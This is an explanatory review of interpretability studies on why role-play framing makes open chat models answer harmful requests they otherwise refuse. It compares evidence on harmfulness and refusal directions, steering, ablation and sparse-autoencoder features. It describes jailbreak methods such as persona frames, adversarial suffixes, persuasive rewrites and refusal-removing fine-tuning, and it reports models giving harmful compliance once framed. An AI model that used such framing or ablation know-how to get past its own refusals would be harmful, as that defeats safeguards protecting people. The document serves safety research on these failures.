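# Whether role-play framing suppresses harm recognition or only the refusal response in language models

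## What activations can show when a model complies in character

Role-play framing surrounds a request with text that gives a language model a persona, a scenario or a fictional task. People use it for dialogue, games and interview practice. It can also lead a chat model to answer a harmful request that it declines when asked plainly, and researchers disagree about what changes inside the model when that happens.

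*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) includes an example in which Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, is asked for a defamatory article claiming that a US president is addicted to heroin. The model declines and offers to help with something else. When the user first assigns a character and a scene in which such an article fits, models often comply with the same request, even though the article would do the same harm.

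Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, measured how often models refuse harmful requests with and without role-play framing. They tested four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, giving each request plainly and in four role-play frames. The models refused 41.0 to 99.4% of the plain requests, depending on model and benchmark, and on average 0 to 10.4% of the framed ones. For three of the four models, the plain prompts also included a short system message that the framed prompts lacked, so the role-play text may not explain the whole drop. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found the same pattern in three larger models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, though they counted harmful answers instead of refusals. The rate of harmful answers was 0.5 to 4.5% for bare questions and 65.3 to 88.5% when the prompt assigned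 a persona likely to comply.

### Three candidate explanations

According to the weakened-refusal view, the model's activations (its internal numerical states) still represent the request as harmful. Role-play framing weakens only the refusal signal, the internal state that leads the model to decline.

On the lowered-recognition view, the fictional frame acts earlier, making the model represent the request as less harmful. The refusal signal then weakens because recognition of harm normally drives it.

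On the persona-signal view, role-play framing adds a signal to the model's activations that represents the character it is playing. The further this signal moves the model from its default assistant persona, the less its refusal training applies.

The explanations can overlap. A persona signal could act by weakening refusal, and a frame could lower harm recognition a little and refusal a lot. But they point to different defences, because a monitor that looks for harmfulness in the activations catches a framed request only if the framing leaves that signal detectable.

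### Tokens, layers and the two places to look

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it has a list of numbers for every token, called an activation. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list, so we can treat each activation as a vector in a 4,096-dimensional space.

Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed format called the chat template, in which special tokens mark the start and end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's answer. The model processes these tokens like any other input, so researchers can read its activations there as well as at the request itself. The request position means the tokens of the user's request, or only the last of them. The response-start position means the template tokens between the request and the answer,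 which are the last tokens the model processes before it writes. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, read one token at each position, while Chowdhury and colleagues average over several.

The activation on a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Framing text that follows the request therefore cannot alter the activations on the request, but it can affect those on the response-start tokens, which come after the whole prompt. If a study finds the harmfulness signal intact at the request position but weaker at the response-start position, the placement of the framing text may explain part of the difference.

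### Directions, projections, probes and steering

Much of this research rests on a hypothesis: that a model represents a concept such as harmfulness as a direction in activation space, so that an activation further along the direction carries more of the concept. The simplest way to find a candidate direction is the difference in means:

r = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average activation over prompts that have the property, and μ⁻ is the average over prompts that lack it, at the same layer and position. When the prompts come in matched pairs, the subtraction cancels whatever both prompts in a pair share, as Bajwa and Poesio (2026) explain in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. Without good matching, r also includes any other differences between the two sets, and harmful requests tend to differ from harmless ones in topic too.

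To measure how much of the property an activation x carries, one projects it onto the direction:

p = (x · r) / |r|

The dot product x · r multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and |r| is the length of r. Chowdhury and colleagues use a relative version. They compute the harmful-minus-harmless difference for plain requests (r) and for the same requests inside a frame (δ), then take (δ · r) / (r · r). A value near one means the frame has left the contrast along r about as strong as it was, while a value near zero means the contrast along r has almost gone.

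A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that learns from labelled examples to tell activations with the property from activations without it. Its weights also form a direction, which may differ from the difference in means between the two groups. According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a probe gives the direction from which a concept is easiest to read, while the difference in means gives the direction in which activations move when the concept changes.

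Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. Adding a direction r turns an activation x into x + αr, where α sets the strength. Removing r means subtracting the part of x that lies along it, which brings the projection of x onto r to zero. The researcher then compares the model's answers with and without the change.

### Correlation and cause

Projections and probes give correlational evidence. They show that the activations carry information about a property, but the model may not use it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this disconnect between the probe and the model a main limitation of the method, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses.

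*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looks for a direction behind capitulation, in which a model flips its answer. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, it found a direction that had a probe score of 0.632 and passed a careful significance test, but removing that direction did not change the model's behaviour. Removing a direction with a score of 0.778 cut the flips by 4.8 percentage points.

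Steering gives causal evidence. If adding the direction r to a model's activations makes it decline harmless requests, then r can influence refusal. This does not show that role-play framing acts through r, and strong steering may produce activations that no ordinary prompt produces.

A direction that detects a concept well does not always steer the model well. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reported that difference-in-means directions classify true and false statements about as accurately as trained probes do, and have more effect on the model's outputs. Bajwa and Poesio, working with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, found that logistic regression detected deception and high-stakes situations best, while difference in means steered them best. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false claim, they found the reverse. So a probe that detects harmfulness well under role-play may still be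 picking up something other than what the model acts on. A convincing account needs to measure whether the harmfulness signal persists or weakens under role-play, and to show by intervention that the model's answer depends on that signal.

### The refusal direction of 2024

Most work on this question starts from the result of Arditi and colleagues. For 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, they computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at every layer and every template token after the instruction. They then used smaller validation sets to pick, for each model, the vector that best stopped refusals when removed and caused refusals when added, with little other change in behaviour.

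Removing a single direction from each model's activations made it answer harmful requests that it had almost always refused, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

Many researchers understandably took this direction for a measure of harmfulness. Arditi and colleagues had sorted their prompts by whether they were harmful, not by whether the model refused them. With plain prompts, the two methods produce nearly the same groups, since a chat model refuses almost every harmful request in such a set and answers almost every harmless one. The yoga reply also fits this interpretation, because the model gave danger as its reason. Zhao and colleagues list several papers from 2024 and 2025 that assume the refusal direction encodes harmfulness,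 including one that interprets removing it as making the model see the input as harmless.

Arditi and colleagues were more careful, calling "refusal direction" a functional description and writing that the vector might represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning. They also noted that an adversarial suffix (a machine-optimised string of text that defeats refusal) strongly suppressed the direction in their test on one small Qwen model, whereas another group had earlier found that such suffixes barely change the representation of harmfulness. This mismatch was an early hint that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and later experiments tried to distinguish the two.

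Later papers compute "the refusal direction" in different ways, so the term can refer to different vectors. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) still subtracts activations on harmless prompts from activations on harmful ones, using 450 of each. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead subtracts activations on prompts the model did not refuse from activations on prompts it refused, which fits the term better.

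The claim that there is only one such direction has also weakened. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for eleven kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal (declining harmless requests). In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), removing a single direction ended refusal in an OLMo and a Qwen model but only lowered a Llama model's refusal rate from 90.0% to 47.5%. That experiment intervened at one layer, whereas Arditi and colleagues intervened at all of them, which may partly explain the remaining refusal in Llama.

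### A toy example with two axes

Suppose a model's activations hold just two numbers, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. In practice, researchers read the two at different positions, but we can set that aside for now. The model declines whenever refusal exceeds 6. A plain harmful request produces (9, 9), so the model declines. A plain harmless request produces (1, 1), so the model answers.

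Suppose the harmful request is put in a role-play frame and the model answers it. On the weakened-refusal view, the point moves to (9, 1), because harmfulness is unchanged and refusal drops sharply. On the lowered-recognition view, it moves to (5, 5), because the request registers as less harmful and refusal falls with it to just below the threshold. The persona-signal view needs a third axis. In its purest form, the point stays at (9, 9), where the refused request was, while a persona score rises from 0 to 8. The model subtracts the persona score from refusal and answers because the result, 9 − 8 = 1, is below the threshold.

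| Request | Harmfulness | Refusal | Persona | Model's response | Projection onto r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plain | 9 | 9 | 0 | declines | 12.7 |
| Harmless, plain | 1 | 1 | 0 | answers | 1.4 |
| Harmful, in character: weakened refusal | 9 | 1 | 0 | answers | 7.1 |
| Harmful, in character: lowered recognition | 5 | 5 | 0 | answers | 7.1 |
| Harmful, in character: persona signal | 9 | 9 | 8 | answers | 12.7 |

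The last column uses the 2024 recipe. The difference between the two plain requests is r = (9, 9) − (1, 1) = (8, 8), which mixes harm and refusal equally. The framed request's projection onto r is 7.1 whether the frame weakened refusal or lowered recognition. A researcher who takes r for harmfulness would report in both cases that the frame had made the request seem less harmful, and would be wrong in the first. Telling the two cases apart requires prompts where harm and refusal don't occur together, such as harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it declines.

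Steering can mislead in a similar way. Adding 8 to the refusal number makes the model decline in all three in-character rows, so restoring refusal does not show which explanation is right. A more informative test changes the quantity that causes compliance under only one explanation. Resetting the persona number to 0 makes the model switch from answering to declining only in the last row.

Real activations will be messier. If the persona signal works by lowering refusal, its point becomes (9, 1) with a persona value of 8, and anyone who measures only harmfulness and refusal won't be able to tell it from the weakened-refusal case.

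### Why the outputs cannot settle it

In all three in-character rows, the user sees an answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models with identical input–output behaviour may carry out radically different computations. Similarly, a single model could reach the same reply here through any of three different computations.

The text of a reply is limited evidence of whether the model recognized harm. A warning in the middle of the answer could reflect an active harmfulness signal, or it could be a line that suits the character. The absence of a warning also proves little, since a model may register harm without writing about it. Asking the model afterwards whether the request was harmful gives it a new prompt to process, and its answer may not describe its state when it wrote the earlier reply.

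Even classifying a model's outputs requires care. Arditi and colleagues detect refusals by stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and use a separate classifier to judge whether content is harmful. Chowdhury and colleagues sort replies into refusal, harmful compliance and other, because a model can fail to refuse and still give no concrete help.

Reading activations requires access to a model's internals, which companies that offer a model only as a service rarely give outsiders. Nearly all the evidence on role-play therefore comes from open models, mostly of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

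## Evidence that harmfulness and refusal are encoded separately

To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao and colleagues collected harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it declines. They studied three open chat models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They concluded that the models represent harmfulness mainly at the end of the request and refusal mainly in the template tokens that follow.

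They first deleted the chat template tokens after the request and gave the models harmful instructions from AdvBench, a widely used set of bluntly worded ones. Refusals fell from 100% to 85.3% on Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% on Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% on Qwen2. Because the requests were word for word the same, part of what makes these models refuse seems to form only when they process the template tokens. This raised the question of what the activations contain when the model has read the whole request but not yet the template.

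### Sorting the mistakes into clusters

Zhao and colleagues compared the last token of the request with the last template token before the answer. At each position and layer they computed two average activations, one over harmful requests that the model declined and one over harmless requests that it answered. These averages are the centres of two clusters. For any other request, with activation h, they then calculated

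s(h) = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_accepted harmless)

where cos is the cosine similarity: the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A request with cosines of 0.7 and 0.5 to the two centres, for example, scores 0.2 and goes with the refused harmful requests. A negative score puts it with the accepted harmless ones.

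The model's mistakes show whether the clusters follow harmfulness or its response. If a harmful request that the model answered lands near the refused harmful requests, the clusters follow harmfulness. If it lands near the accepted harmless requests, they follow the response.

The harmless requests that the models declined came from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as one about how to "strangle options" (a trading strategy). Harmful requests that the models answered were harder to find, because the models declined nearly everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, a similar set. Zhao and colleagues therefore added Sorry-Bench, which covers 44 classes of unsafe request, including some that models often answer.

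At the request position, the requests that the models handled wrongly grouped by harmfulness. In all three models and across the layers, harmful requests that the model had answered lay mostly with refused harmful ones, and harmless requests that it had declined lay mostly with accepted harmless ones. At the response-start position, the answered harmful requests instead lay with the accepted harmless ones, and the declined harmless requests lay with the refused harmful ones. This change appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2.

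Zhao and colleagues also tested the two tokens before the end of the request and every template token after it. In results averaged over layers 9 to 20, the last token of the request was the only position where both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness in all three models.

### Two scores and two directions

To get one number per request, they averaged over all L layers:

Δ_harmful = (1/L) Σ [cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)], at the request position

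Δ_refuse = (1/L) Σ [cos(h, μ_refused) − cos(h, μ_accepted)], at the response-start position

Zhao and colleagues call these measures the model's "beliefs" of harmfulness and refusal. Because they measure closeness to a cluster, "harmfulness score" and "refusal score" are safer names.

On Llama 2, the two scores rose and fell together for requests that the model handled correctly. Harmless requests that it refused had low harmfulness scores. Many harmful requests that it answered had positive harmfulness scores, but some did not, and the model may have complied with those partly because it represented them as less harmful.

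The same cluster centres give a harmfulness direction, μ_harmful − μ_harmless at the request position, and a refusal direction, μ_refused − μ_accepted at the response-start position. On Llama 2 the cosine between them averaged about 0.1. For comparison, new requests had an average cosine with the refusal direction of 0.57 when the model declined them and −0.14 when it answered them. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, so the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly at right angles but probably related.

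*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports a similar cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions, 0.16, for GPT-OSS, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. A single figure per model leaves out some variation across layers. *HARC* (2026) finds the two directions tightly coupled in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and furthest apart in the late layers.

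Zhao and colleagues then added each direction to the activations of harmless requests. Llama 3 refused up to 94% of these requests with the harmfulness direction (added at layer 9) and 100% with the refusal direction (added at layer 11). On Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction was much less effective than the refusal direction. The researchers suggest that the harmfulness signal contributes to refusal but is sometimes not enough to cause it alone.

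That explanation is plausible, but the length of the added vector may also matter. Zhao and colleagues added each direction at its natural length, and a short vector changes an activation less than a long one. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* describes one earlier failure to steer with a raw difference in means as an artefact of magnitude.

### The reply inversion task

Steering along either direction can make a model refuse, so the steering results do not show that the two directions encode different things. The harmfulness direction could be a weaker refusal direction. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which raising the harmfulness signal makes the reply sound less like a refusal.

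The researchers took a request, such as a harmless one about how to "kill the lights" in a room, and added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. They told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Without steering, the model should say "No" to a harmless request and "Certainly" to a harmful one. This reverses the usual link between harm and wording, because chat models tend to begin refusals with negative phrases and compliant answers with words like "Certainly".

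Adding a direction that only pushes the model towards the wording of refusal should favour "No", whatever the request. Adding a direction that makes the model represent the request as more harmful should turn "No" into "Certainly". The table gives the results on Qwen2.

| Request | Change to the activations | Answer to "could this cause harm?" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | none | "No" |
| Harmless | add the harmfulness direction | shifts to "Certainly" |
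| Harmless | add the refusal direction | generally stays "No" |
| Harmless | subtract the refusal direction | tends towards "Certainly" |
| Harmful | none | "Certainly" |
| Harmful | subtract the harmfulness direction | shifts to "No" |
| Harmful | subtract the refusal direction | does not shift to "No" |

This is causal evidence because the prompt stays fixed and only the activations change. Adding the harmfulness direction moved the answer towards "Certainly", while the refusal direction had to be subtracted to do the same. If the two directions carried the same quantity, adding either one should move the answer the same way. The harmfulness direction also worked in reverse on harmful requests, so it was not just a general push towards one word.

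Results were similar with other wordings of the question and with Llama 3. Zhao and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for Llama 3 because smaller models sometimes ignored the question and answered the original request. They also tried difference-in-means directions from neighbouring tokens, but the direction from the last token of the request changed the answers most on both Qwen2 and Llama 3.

Zhao and colleagues tested the two directions in the table at different token positions. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. Adding the refusal direction there had almost no effect, so they added it to every input token, including the question and the template. Their view that refusal forms late in the prompt would explain why they had to add the refusal direction to later tokens too, but the experiment doesn't show what the two directions would do under identical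 conditions.

Counting "No" as a refusal is also a problem, because a model that outputs "No" here has answered the question, whereas a model that refuses would decline to assess the request at all. The task therefore shows fairly directly that the harmfulness direction changes the model's answer about harm. It provides less evidence about the refusal direction, beyond showing that this direction affects the choice between a negative and an affirmative reply.

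Attempts to repeat this kind of steering have had mixed results. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, one steering effect disappeared in a stricter test that compared the harm direction with a random direction of equal length. The harm direction flipped no replies and pushed them towards "safe", so the remaining evidence for the causal claim comes from a Qwen model.

### What jailbreaks do to the two scores

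Zhao and colleagues used their two scores to compare refused harmful requests with three kinds of jailbreak: adversarial suffixes, persuasive rewrites that add arguments for answering the request, and prompt templates that place the request inside a longer prepared text.

Suffixes and templates generally brought the refusal score below zero, while the harmfulness score remained high in some cases. Some persuasive rewrites brought both scores below zero, so the requests looked harmless by this measure.

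Of the three, prompt templates are closest to role-play framing. Zhao and colleagues' example gives the model a name, a backstory and a manner of speaking, then ends with the harmful request. But their persuasion example also borrows from fiction, by presenting the request as a hypothetical exercise with an educational purpose. We therefore cannot rely on the template result alone to judge role-play.

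A persuasive rewrite also changes the request itself and may make it milder or vaguer. In that case, a lower harmfulness score could accurately reflect a less harmful request rather than a failure to recognise harm.

The template result differs between models. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness score as a detector, called Latent Guard, which flags a prompt when the score is above zero. It flagged every successful template prompt on both Llama models but only 53.5% on Qwen2, where the rest scored as harmless.

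Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to answer other harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of those requests stayed almost the same. This supports the separation between harmfulness and refusal using prompts that contain no framing.

They describe the paper as "an existence proof" and do not claim to have found every way models represent the two concepts. They tested only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and caution that their findings may not hold for larger ones.

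### What else the request position may reflect

When researchers compute a difference in means at the last token of the request, the result can reflect which token it is as well as whether the request is harmful. For instance, the harmful set may be mostly commands without a full stop, while the harmless set has more questions.

Following Zhao and colleagues, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computes a harm direction at the last token of the instruction for 75 pretraining runs. In 71 of them, the identity of this token explained how far each prompt projected onto the direction. When the analysis compared only prompts with the same ending, projections from pairs of models with the same data recipe still had an average corrected correlation of 0.74 on most recipes. The ending therefore does not account for all of the signal, but a raw projection at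 this position may reflect punctuation as well as harm.

A harmfulness direction can also reflect vocabulary. In OLMo 3 7B, an open model with public checkpoints from throughout its training, a direction from near the start of training already separates harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC above 0.9. (AUROC is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The network has learned almost nothing by then, so the direction must rely on which words appear. When the test prompts are reworded but keep their meaning, the early AUROC drops to roughly 0.6 to 0.8, then gradually rises as training continues. Adding directions from later checkpoints to the finished chat model's activations can raise refusals close to 100%, but subtracting them lowers refusals only modestly, which suggests that harmfulness is one of several inputs to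 refusal.

Harm directions are easy to find. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) recovered stable ones with three different methods, using only 100 labelled examples per class. It is harder to show that such a direction tracks harm rather than the style of a data set.

This objection partly applies to the clustering test. Zhao and colleagues' harmless centre includes XSTest questions that the models answered, and the harmless requests that the models declined also come from XSTest. A shared style could therefore make the two groups cluster together at the request position. Style does not easily explain the switch at the response-start position, because the prompts are the same there, and it does not explain why adding the harmfulness direction changes the model's answer about harm. These two results are stronger evidence for the separation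 than the clusters at the request position alone.

### How many refusal directions are there?

Zhao and colleagues treat refusal as one direction, as Arditi and colleagues did. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, argue that there are many refusal directions. They searched for vectors by gradient descent, which adjusts a vector step by step to improve its score on a chosen goal, instead of by subtracting averages. Their goal was that adding the vector should make the model decline harmless requests, and that removing it should make the model answer harmful ones without changing its answers to harmless ones.

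They then extended the search from single vectors to cones. A cone is the set of all vectors that one can make by adding up a few basis vectors b₁, …, b_N with weights that are zero or positive:

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions, each of which should affect refusal, with up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions, though the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions increased.

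Wollschläger and colleagues' work is also relevant to the cosine of 0.1, because it shows that directions at right angles can still affect each other. They found a refusal direction exactly at right angles to the difference-in-means one. Researchers often treat such directions as independent because removing one from an activation leaves its projection onto the other unchanged at that layer. But when Wollschläger and colleagues removed either direction, the activations aligned less with the other in later layers, because those layers combine the two in non-linear ways.

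Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one from the activations leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions nearly met this standard. On Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together weakened refusal further, and removing four or more weakened it more than removing the difference-in-means direction did. However, the search used the same target answers for every direction, which Wollschläger and colleagues say may limit how distinct the underlying mechanisms are.

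A low cosine similarity is thus weak evidence that the model encodes harmfulness and refusal separately, and the reply inversion task is better evidence. The two can be separate without passing the stricter test. If harm recognition normally causes refusal, changing the harmfulness signal should change the refusal signal even if the model represents them separately.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* examines eleven categories of refusal, including some that do not involve harm, such as refusing requests that the model lacks the ability to fulfil or that are too vague to answer. On Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between the refusal directions for different categories were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly orthogonal. The safety categories were closer to each other than to the rest. Since a model can refuse a harmless question because it is vague, refusal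 cannot simply be the model's representation of harm.

Adding any of the eleven directions had about the same effect on how often the models refused, but the style of the refusals varied. Some directions led the models to comment that they weren't human, while others led them to object on moral grounds or briefly express confusion.

Removing a direction gave different results, measured by the share of harmful prompts that switched from refusal to an answer. On Gemma 2 9B, removing a direction from any single category switched at most 14.1% of prompts, whereas removing one from a mixture of all eleven categories switched 81.1%. On Llama 3 8B, the best single category reached 39.1% and the mixture 69.5%. On Qwen 7B, single categories ranged from 0.9% to 73.5%, and the mixture reached 87.1%.

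These results help explain why the two camps disagree. Adding a vector shows only that it can trigger refusal, and because many vectors can, steering makes refusal look like a single control. Testing whether the model depends on a vector requires removing it, and removing one category's vector is often not enough to stop refusal. Similarly, the harmfulness direction makes Llama 3 decline harmless requests, but so many other vectors do the same that this is weak evidence of what the direction represents.

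*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) finds more support for a single direction, at least for harmful requests. Removing one direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20% without affecting harmless ones, and the direction was highly consistent across tasks. Harmless requests that the model wrongly declined did not follow this pattern, and their activations overlapped with those of requests it had answered. This is hard to reconcile with the response-start result of Zhao and colleagues, in which declined harmless requests grouped with refused harmful ones, although the two papers use different models and tasks.

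Models may also represent harmfulness with more than one direction. Zhao and colleagues computed separate directions for each risk category in a data set of harmful questions. On Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for other categories, while the corresponding figure for refusal directions was 0.89. They then subtracted a harmfulness direction while asking the model whether requests about hate, harassment and violence could cause harm. The model answered "No" every time with the direction from the same category, 32% of the time with the one from political campaigning, and 52% of the time with the average direction over all categories. A study that measures only a single general harm direction could therefore miss a signal specific to one kind of harm and wrongly report that a frame had lowered recognition.

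### Harm features that drive refusal features

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the separation in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with a different tool. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to something people can name, such as a topic or a tone.

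For each of seven categories of harm, they selected the features in each model most closely aligned with the refusal direction, then kept those with the largest estimated effect on the start of the reply. They labelled features that appeared in all seven categories as refusal features (seven in Gemma and ten in Llama) and those that appeared in only some as harm features. The idea is that refusal works in much the same way whatever the subject, whereas violence and drugs are different concepts.

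To test whether harm features drive refusal features, they suppressed the harm features and measured the refusal features on the template tokens. Refusal features fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% when they suppressed random features. The first word of a refusal, usually "I", also became much less likely. This supports the idea, also proposed by Zhao and colleagues, that harm features on the request activate refusal features on later tokens.

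The feature labels are less certain than these numbers, because Yeo and colleagues drew both sets from features that already resembled the refusal direction. If the harmfulness direction is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, as the cosine on Llama 2 suggests, this selection would have excluded many of the features that best represent harmfulness. The features they labeled as harm might be parts of refusal that respond to particular subjects.

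They also compared harmful requests in disguised wording with plain versions of the same requests. The table shows how much each feature set's activation fell when the requests were disguised, as a share of its activation on the plain versions.

| Model | Features | Disguise succeeded | Disguise failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | refusal | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | harm | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | refusal | 0.40 | 0.10 |
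| Llama 3.1 8B | harm | 0.10 | 0.05 |

On Llama, the successful disguises lowered the refusal features but barely changed the harm features, which fits the view that the disguises weaken refusal. On Gemma, both fell, the harm features by about half. Yeo and colleagues traced most of the large Gemma difference to the final chat tokens, so it may reflect a weaker signal where the response starts rather than at the request.

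A further test, closer to role-play, kept the harmful request unchanged and added a short suffix that presented it as fiction or satire. In the Gemma example, the refusal features dropped sharply at the word that marks the text as fictional. Once that word was there, suppressing the harm features as well had much less additional effect. The fictional label seems to have interrupted the route from harm to refusal, but the experiment does not show whether it weakened the harm features or blocked the refusal response, since either would leave the refusal features low.

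## The view that the request is still recognised as harmful and only refusal weakens

Yeo and colleagues' fiction test left the question open for role-play. Settling it requires measuring harm recognition and refusal in the same prompts, which Chowdhury and colleagues designed their August 2026 preprint to do. In the models they tested, successful role-play left the contrast between harmful and harmless requests mostly intact at the request position but much weaker at the response-start position. They call this pattern safety-relay attenuation, where the relay is whatever carries recognised harm forward to the answer. This is a more precise version of the weakened-refusal view, and their study is the most direct test of that view on role-play.

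### Matched requests in four frames

The main experiments cover Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B. The harmful requests come from two standard benchmarks, AdvBench (520 requests) and HarmBench (400). The researchers pair each harmful request with a harmless counterpart and put both into the same frames, so subtracting one from the other cancels what the frame adds to both, such as military vocabulary or a required report format.

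Chowdhury's team wrote four frames. One casts the model as an analyst preparing a technical assessment of threats, and another as an intelligence officer writing a military briefing. The other two are a historian's case study and a security exercise that simulates an attacker. Each frame has a persona, a scenario that contains the request, and closing instructions on the task, the rules and the form of the answer. Because all four use professional roles, the results may not carry over to games, companion characters or villains.

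The central comparison is between two groups of requests that the model refuses when asked plainly. The model stops refusing requests in the reversed group once they are framed as role-play, but still refuses those in the retained group. If framing works by making requests look less harmful to the model, the harm signal should weaken more in the reversed group.

### Harmfulness retention and refusal transfer

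At each layer, the researchers average the activations over all the tokens at a position, then over all the requests in a group. They subtract the harmless average from the harmful one to get the plain contrast r and the framed contrast δ, and then take the relative projection of δ on r:

ρ(δ | r) = (δ · r) / (r · r + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Harmfulness retention is ρ at the request position, and refusal transfer is ρ at the response-start position. Each compares the framed contrast with the plain contrast at the same position. The main results average the scores over the last quarter of the layers (the last eight of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B).

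Suppose activations have two entries, and at the response-start position the plain contrast is r = (4, 0) and the framed contrast is δ = (0.4, 0.9). The dot product is 4 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.9 = 1.6, and r · r is 16, so refusal transfer is 1.6 / 16 = 0.10, meaning that only a tenth of the plain contrast remains along its original direction.

That score combines a change in length with a change in direction. The length of δ is √(0.16 + 0.81) ≈ 0.98, against 4 for r, so the contrast has shrunk to about 0.25 of its former length (the norm ratio). Its direction has also changed, since the cosine between δ and r is about 0.41. The score is the product of the two, 0.25 × 0.41 ≈ 0.10. A framed contrast of (0.4, 0) would also score 0.10, with a norm ratio of 0.10 and a cosine of 1, so the score alone is not enough to tell whether the contrast shrank or changed direction.

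If r is again (4, 0) at the request position and δ is (3, 2), retention is 12 / 16 = 0.75, the norm ratio is 0.90 and the cosine is 0.83. The models produced values close to these at that position.

### Results in the late layers

| Benchmark | Model | Retention, refusal reversed | Retention, refusal retained | Transfer, refusal reversed | Transfer, refusal retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.803 | 0.834 | 0.141 | 0.297 |
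| AdvBench | Gemma 2 9B | 0.802 | 0.739 | 0.114 | 0.263 |
| AdvBench | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.746 | 0.735 | 0.094 | 0.303 |
| AdvBench | Qwen3 14B | 0.756 | no cases | 0.067 | no cases |
| HarmBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.851 | 0.853 | 0.253 | 0.403 |
| HarmBench | Gemma 2 9B | 0.827 | 0.766 | 0.165 | 0.349 |
| HarmBench | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.794 | 0.756 | 0.180 | 0.358 |
| HarmBench | Qwen3 14B | 0.876 | no cases | 0.091 | no cases |

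On AdvBench, the reversed requests kept 0.75 to 0.80 of the harmful–harmless contrast at the request position but only 0.07 to 0.14 at the response-start position. The retained requests kept about the same share at the request position and 0.26 to 0.30 at the response-start position. HarmBench showed the same pattern, though both groups kept somewhat more of the contrast at the response-start position.

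The retention columns matter most for choosing between the views. If role-play worked by making requests look less harmful, retention should be lower for requests the model stopped refusing than for those it still refused. The difference is never more than 0.063, and in Gemma and Qwen2.5 retention is slightly higher for the requests the model stopped refusing.

The low transfer scores are less informative because they partly reflect the model's behaviour. In plain prompts, the response-start contrast separates requests the model is about to refuse from requests it is about to answer. Inside a successful frame, the model is about to answer both kinds, so the contrast should shrink whether the frame lowered recognition or only weakened refusal. The scores do count against the strictest persona-signal account, in which the refusal signal stays high and a separate signal overrides it, because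 under that account the contrast would not shrink.

Retention also cannot detect a frame that makes harmful and harmless requests seem less harmful by the same amount, because it measures only the difference between them. Suppose the model's harmfulness reading is 9 for a plain harmful request and 1 for its harmless counterpart, and a frame lowers these to 5 and −3. The difference is 8 in both cases, so retention is a perfect 1, even though the harmful request now reads as much less harmful.

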